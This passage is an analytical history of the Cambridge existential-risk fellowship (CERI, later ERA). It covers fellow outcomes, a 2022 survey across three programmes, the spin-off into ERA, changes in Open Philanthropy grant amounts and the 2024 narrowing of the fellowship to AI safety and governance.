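In late 2023, ERA profiled six former fellows, two of whom, Brewer and Weiler, were from 2022. It warned that the profiles were examples, not a representative sample or proof of the programme's impact. Brewer had just finished a summer fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, studying cases of rapid regulatory change in the United States. Weiler was a data scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, where she worked on early warning of conflicts within countries outside the EU. Her forum profile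 still listed the centre as her employer in January 2026.

After the fellowship ended, staff from CSER and ALLFED, a nonprofit that researches how to feed people after a catastrophe, contacted Weiler about a joint project on reducing nuclear risk. She thought this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship.

At least two fellows later worked for the programme. Delaney joined ERA's staff. Von Knebel was one of its seven research managers in 2023, according to Trinity College Cambridge.

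In December 2026, ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page listed seven of the 21 fellows:

- Davies, at the UK AI Security Institute
- Brewer, at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy)
- Chaudhry, at the Future of Life Institute
- Delaney, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)
- Von Knebel, at the Institute for Law & AI
- Gade, at Conjecture
- Ezell, at Harvard University

IAPS's *Oscar Delaney* page listed Delaney as a research assistant in March 2025, and that December The Cipher Brief's *Oscar Delaney* page described research on what frontier AI means for national security.

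Four of the seven (Chaudhry, Delaney, Ezell and von Knebel) spent the summer of 2022 on subjects other than AI. This fits the organisers' hope that research training would be useful whatever the topic, but it is weak evidence. ERA picked people for the page because they work on risks from frontier AI, so the page can't show how many fellows switched to AI or what the other 14 are doing. None of the seven were in the nuclear track, so the page doesn't support Aldred's argument that nuclear research prepares people well for AI governance.

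## What fellows reported, and how the fellowship became ERA

The best evidence of what the 2022 fellows got out of their summer is a survey that covered three programmes. A forum user who posts as L Rudolf L ran it with organisers from CERI, SERI and CHERI, who met to agree on one set of questions. As disclosed in the survey post, L Rudolf L had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design the fellowship's application process, but didn't help run the fellowship day to day.

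The three programmes were alike in most ways, but differed a lot in how much time fellows spent together.

| | Cambridge (CERI) | Stanford (SERI) | Switzerland (CHERI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fellows | 24 | 33 | 21 |
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Format | Living and working together | 12 in person, 21 remote | Mostly remote, with at least a week and a weekend together |
| Pay | £5,600 | $7,500 | CHF 6,000 |

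Fellows received questionnaires at the beginning, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 filled in at least one and 50 filled in the last. To stay anonymous, they identified themselves with a code made from personal details. Many didn't use the code again or couldn't reproduce it, so L Rudolf L could link first and last answers for only 25 people. If the programmes were equally well represented, only about eight of those 25 were from Cambridge. Fellows gave their programme only in the last questionnaire, so nobody can identify the early answers of Cambridge fellows who skipped it.

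### Careers

Fellows estimated how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. Across the three programmes, the average estimate was already about 80% at the start, and it didn't rise over the summer.

L Rudolf L suggested that the starting figure left little room for improvement, which probably explains much of the result. A rise from 80% to 85% would remove a quarter of the remaining doubt but would be hard to detect among 25 people. The result is still a problem for anyone who hoped the fellowship would persuade people to enter the field. CERI chose applicants partly for their motivation to reduce existential risk, and it seems to have chosen people who had largely made up their minds.

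The fellowship could still have made those careers more likely to succeed, or helped some fellows discover that research didn't suit them. For the latter, a lower estimate at the end of the summer would be a useful result. Fellows' estimates of their own futures can't distinguish between these possibilities. In mid-2023 ERA's staff guessed, from personal contact and "rough googling", that about 80% of past fellows were still doing relevant work and about 60% were doing direct research. Those figures are close to the 2022 fellows' predictions, but most alumni were still students, and some would have stayed in the field without the fellowship.

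In the first questionnaire, fellows also said what they would have done without a place. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk, research or study on their own, nothing related to a career, and a job in another part of effective altruism. These answers broadly support Aldred's view that most people would otherwise have spent the summer on something less relevant. But his ratio of at least 20 unrelated internships for every independently funded research project looks too high for this group. Few fellows had planned similar research on their own, but several who had planned it mentioned grants from a programme backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November, so later applicants didn't have that option.

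Fellows also ranked the greatest existential risks at the start and end of the summer. AI was well ahead both times, and climate change ranked lower at the end. The programmes may have influenced the ranking, since they had organised their projects around the four risks that dominated it: AI, biosecurity, nuclear war and climate change.

### Research skills

Fellows rated the research skills they gained at 5.7 on average, on a scale where 5 meant what they would expect from an academic internship of similar length. They also ranked learning to do research among the most valuable benefits, along with networking and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs. Yet they felt no more comfortable than at the start about taking on a research project lasting a year or more.

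The average stayed flat because many fellows became slightly more comfortable while a few became much less so. L Rudolf L thought those few might have had a "rude awakening to the realities of research" and worried that some had burnt out or lost motivation. A fellow who learns how hard research is can become better at it and less confident at the same time, which would explain both results. Alternatively, fellows may have learnt little and rated the training highly because they wanted the summer to have been worthwhile.

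As a rough check on the confidence scores, the survey also asked how comfortable fellows would be running an entrepreneurial project, such as starting an organisation or organising a large event, which the programmes weren't mainly designed to teach. Comfort with that rose more than comfort with research in all three programmes, so the research training probably wasn't what made fellows more confident.

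The 5.7 figure is modest, and many fellows, especially the undergraduates, were probably comparing the programme with an internship they had never done. L Rudolf L suggested asking mentors whether fellows had improved, and a reader agreed that this would be the easiest next step. Mentors' assessments would be better than another self-rating, although mentors who saw a fellow for an hour a week might not notice much, and some would want to be kind. A stronger test would be to have someone mark short research proposals from before and after the summer without knowing which were which.

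### What was different about Cambridge

Fellows in all three programmes rated their enjoyment highly, at 8 to 9 out of 10 on average. Cambridge's average was about a point higher than the other two. Fellows who attended fully in person gave higher ratings than the rest, and nearly all the Cambridge fellows attended fully in person, so the difference may be due to living and working together rather than to anything else CERI did.

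Most Cambridge fellows credited themselves with more than half of their project idea, while almost every Stanford fellow claimed less than half. This fits CERI's application process, which rewarded people who had worked out a question of their own. Developing their own ideas gave fellows practice in choosing a problem, which is a large part of research, but it also gave beginners more chances to choose a bad one. The survey can't show which approach led to better projects.

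Cambridge and Stanford fellows were over-represented among those who gave their mentor full marks for both usefulness and friendliness. Nearly everyone across the programmes found their mentor pleasant, but usefulness scores clustered around two levels. There may have been two kinds of mentoring experience, or some fellows may have misread the scale, on which the lowest score meant only "not very useful".

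One Cambridge fellow reported losing 200 hours to organisational problems, which is half of a ten-week summer at 40 hours a week. The same fellow gave the programme 1 out of 10 for research skills but 7 out of 10 for enjoyment. L Rudolf L admitted that the question was badly worded and that some people may have reported how much time they could have saved if everything had been perfect. Three Swiss fellows reported losing between 30 and 100 hours. The Cambridge answer was an extreme outlier, so it isn't evidence of general disorganisation, but that fellow's low score for research skills suggests that something went wrong.

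All but two of the fellows who answered were happy with their pay. L Rudolf L noted that CERI paid much more than it had in 2021. This may refer to the total, since weekly pay seems to have risen only modestly, or it could mean that some of the 2021 grant never went to fellows.

Women made up between 14% and 30% of the fellows, depending on the programme. Cambridge seems to have done best at recruiting them. Women and men reported similar levels of enjoyment and belonging, although the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

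### Was bringing people together worth the money?

At the end of their programme, fully remote fellows had about four other participants they felt able to ask for a career favour, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, compared with about ten for everyone else. Remote fellows also expected to stay in touch with two people, compared with about five for the others. These differences are important because networking was one of the benefits fellows valued most.

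But fellows who spent only part of the programme together did about as well on these measures as those who were together throughout. This is awkward for CERI, which spent much of its 2022 budget on bringing fellows to Cambridge. CHERI had wanted to test whether a shorter time together would give most of the same benefits, and for networking it seems to.

Most partly in-person fellows were on the Swiss programme and most fully in-person fellows were in Cambridge, so differences in the people or the organisers could hide a benefit of staying longer. The networking measures also leave out the research help fellows could give one another in the office. CHERI ran its next fellowship in person for the full eight weeks, though a shorter stay would have been a sensible option to test when money was tight.

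### Newcomers in Chicago

An organiser of a similar fellowship at the University of Chicago reported a very different result. About two-thirds of its 2022 fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Among those who hadn't known about existential risk, the organiser saw a "dramatic increase" in familiarity with it and in how important they thought it was. Many also wrote that they now intended to work on it, when they hadn't before.

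Chicago had used its own survey, so the results can't be compared directly. A CERI organiser replied that Cambridge had probably selected more strongly for previous involvement, and that the two programmes probably had different ideas of how they would do good. Both points seem right. A programme for newcomers has more room to change people's plans, while a programme for committed people may be more likely to produce researchers.

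The Swiss results suggest that newcomers don't all become more committed. Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's founder, explained that CHERI had deliberately accepted some applicants who knew less about existential risk, as a high-risk, high-reward choice. Its fellows were less committed on average than those at Cambridge and Stanford. One CHERI fellow reported the largest increase in their estimated chance of an existential risk career, but four others at CHERI lowered their estimates substantially.

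None of these programmes had a comparison group. CERI was well placed to create one, because it had hundreds of rejected applicants, some of whom must have come close to getting a place. Asking 20 or 30 of them the same questions a year later would have provided better evidence of the fellowship's effect on careers than the joint survey could.

### Leaving CERI

Before the survey results were complete, CERI was reconsidering the fellowship. In September 2022 Aldred told prospective applicants that the 2023 round wasn't open yet because the team was evaluating its impact and thinking about long-term strategy. He promised a forum post "if and when" it opened.

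In December the Existential Risk Alliance announced that it would run the fellowship from then on. CERI would go back to being a student group for people in Cambridge, with projects such as the HackX event. The fellowship was therefore spun off as well as renamed. CERI continued at least for a time, since Open Philanthropy separately gave it £39,270 for student group expenses.

Nandini Shiralkar, who became ERA's executive director, described it as a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also helped with operations. A fiscal sponsor gives a project a legal home and handles its money, so a small team could run a large fellowship without first setting up its own organisation.

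The announcement gave mostly practical reasons for the new name. The field already had CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI, and the team was spending time explaining which one it was. The team also hoped a new name would reach different people, and liked that "ERA" was short and had positive associations.

One reader would have kept "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige, which they thought people in effective altruism tend to underrate. Shiralkar replied that the new name would make it easier to run a similar programme elsewhere, and that this outweighed the loss. The 2023 programme would still be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship.

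That compromise addressed most of the objection, because fellows could still put "Cambridge" on their CVs. There is less evidence that the new name helped with recruitment. ERA received slightly fewer applications in 2023 than CERI had the year before, though the mix of applicants may have changed. The option to move hasn't mattered much either, because ERA's main fellowship is still in Cambridge.

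### The first summer as ERA

The 2023 fellowship lasted eight weeks, from 3 July to 25 August, two weeks shorter than the year before. ERA offered pay equivalent to £31,200 a year, or about £4,800 for the summer. The total was less than the 2022 stipend, but the weekly rate was slightly higher (£600 instead of £560).

Trinity College Cambridge reported that 31 fellows came to Cambridge in 2023, but that may not be quite right. ERA's review of the summer mentioned remote fellows and described bringing 24 researchers together, so the simplest explanation is that 24 attended in person and seven took part remotely. Shiralkar's total of over 60 fellows by the end of that summer must have included the remote ones, because counting only 24 for 2023 would bring the total to 58.

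The main change was the addition of research managers for each subject, who met every fellow weekly to discuss the project and the fellow's career. This gave fellows someone to turn to if their mentor wasn't much help. The role seems to have grown out of the track leads' work in 2022, since ERA now lists Aldred among its past research managers. It also lists Herbie Bradley and Dewi Erwan, the two unexplained people in the 2022 symposium photo, so they were probably staff rather than fellows.

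Four of the 2022 fellows were on the 2023 team: Delaney, von Knebel, Futerman and Pálya. Futerman managed the climate projects, and Pálya was community manager.

ERA also did more to introduce newcomers to the field. Some of the 2023 fellows had never explicitly worked on existential risk, so the summer began with a two-day workshop on its main ideas and methods. The least experienced fellows seemed to benefit most from it. The full program included 34 talks and other speaker events, and several discussion groups.

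In the survey after the 2023 programme, fellows gave an average of 8.4 out of 10 for the knowledge they had gained and 7.1 for research skills. The research skills score can't be compared with the 5.7 from 2022, which used an academic internship as its reference point. But its being lower than the knowledge score fits fellows' comments. Many noticed a lack of training in the research methods they needed, and ERA agreed that its attempts to provide this training had been rather unsuccessful.

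### Larger grants, later reduced

Open Philanthropy continued to fund the fellowship after the spin-off. The amounts in its grant records have changed over time, sometimes by a lot.

| Grant | Purpose | First listed | Later listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Fellowship on existential risks | £815,760 ($1,014,116) | £661,720 ($822,620) |
| 2024 | Fellowship on risks from advanced AI | £809,000 ($1,015,101) | £809,000 ($832,814) |
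| 2025 programmes | Two AI fellowships and a conference | £1,876,458 ($2,344,072) | No change found |

Open Philanthropy changed the 2023 amount in April 2025 without giving a reason. For the 2024 grant, Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2024), a page from the foundation that pays many of Open Philanthropy's grants, gives the original amount in pounds and dollars. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* gives the same amount in pounds but a much lower dollar figure. This implies an exchange rate of about $1.03 to the pound, compared with $1.25 in the first version. Someone probably reduced the dollar amount and forgot to update the pounds, in which case the revised grant was about £664,000.

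Both grants therefore seem to have fallen by a little under a fifth, perhaps because ERA spent less than it budgeted. This makes it more likely that the disputed 2022 grant also started at £550,000 and shrank later, although that would be a fall of about 30%.

At the revised amount, the 2023 grant comes to about $26,500 per fellow, compared with $21,000 in 2022, although the 2023 programme was shorter. Some of the increase presumably paid for the research managers. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* records a grant more than twice the original amount of either earlier grant, but this one also covered a second fellowship and a conference on technical AI governance.

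### The narrowing to AI

In 2024 ERA dropped nuclear war, climate change, biosecurity and its miscellaneous track, and accepted only projects on AI safety and governance. It explained that it wanted to focus its resources on AI as the technology became more capable, and suggested that people who wanted to research other risks apply to the University of Chicago's programme (ERA, 2024). That programme was also getting new funding (Open Philanthropy, *University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program 2024*).

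Von Knebel, who had left ERA by then, asked what had changed, since AI had been growing more capable in 2023 too. ERA replied that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers and that ERA was working closely with several AI groups there. More importantly, it said, its AI alumni had done well. Four of the six former fellows it had profiled were working on AI safety projects.

The four-out-of-six figure is poor evidence because ERA itself said the profiles weren't a representative sample. Von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows, added that there had been more AI fellows and that, as far as von Knebel could recall, they had been more senior on average. More AI jobs had also opened up. The Cambridge research groups weren't new, and by the same logic, having CSER nearby was a reason to keep covering many risks.

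Futerman made a similar case from the climate side. Futerman thought Cambridge's strength was that people working on different risks could learn from one another there, while London might have been a better place for a programme only on AI governance. There had been only seven climate fellows, too few and mostly too recent to judge. In another non-AI track from 2022, 75% of fellows already had jobs or PhD offers related to existential risk from AI, which Futerman thought was about as good as the AI track's record.

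Futerman didn't name that track. The figure probably represents three people out of four, which would fit the nuclear track, with its four known fellows, or the miscellaneous track if one of the missing fellows belonged to it. If it was the nuclear track, Aldred's idea that nuclear research could lead to a career in AI governance has more support than ERA's alumni page suggests.

Futerman also gave the best argument for the change: junior people could find jobs in AI safety much more easily than in other existential risk work, which made training in it more useful. But Futerman added that many AI fellows might have got those jobs anyway, and that the fellowship may have made more difference to people from other fields. On balance Futerman thought the jobs argument favoured the switch, but was not at all sure. That seems fair, and the joint survey supports the doubt, since a summer in a field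 is less likely to change fellows who are already committed to it.

### ERA in 2026

According to its *Careers*, ERA now runs at least five programmes a year, including a fellowship on AI and biosecurity and a residency on the security of frontier AI. Biosecurity has returned, but only where it overlaps with AI. ERA says it has supported more than 200 researchers since 2021, so at least two-thirds of them joined after it narrowed its focus.

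The main fellowship now runs in winter and summer and has three tracks: technical AI safety, AI governance, and technical AI governance, which covers tools for checking and enforcing rules on AI. The winter 2026 round lasted eight weeks, according to *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, but the summer round went back to ten, as in 2022.

The next round begins on 18 January 2027. ERA is offering a £10,000 stipend for ten weeks, nearly 80% more than CERI paid in 2022, and funded positions of six months or more for the best fellows. CERI particularly encouraged undergraduates to apply, while ERA now emphasises researchers at any stage and professionals who want to bring their expertise to AI.
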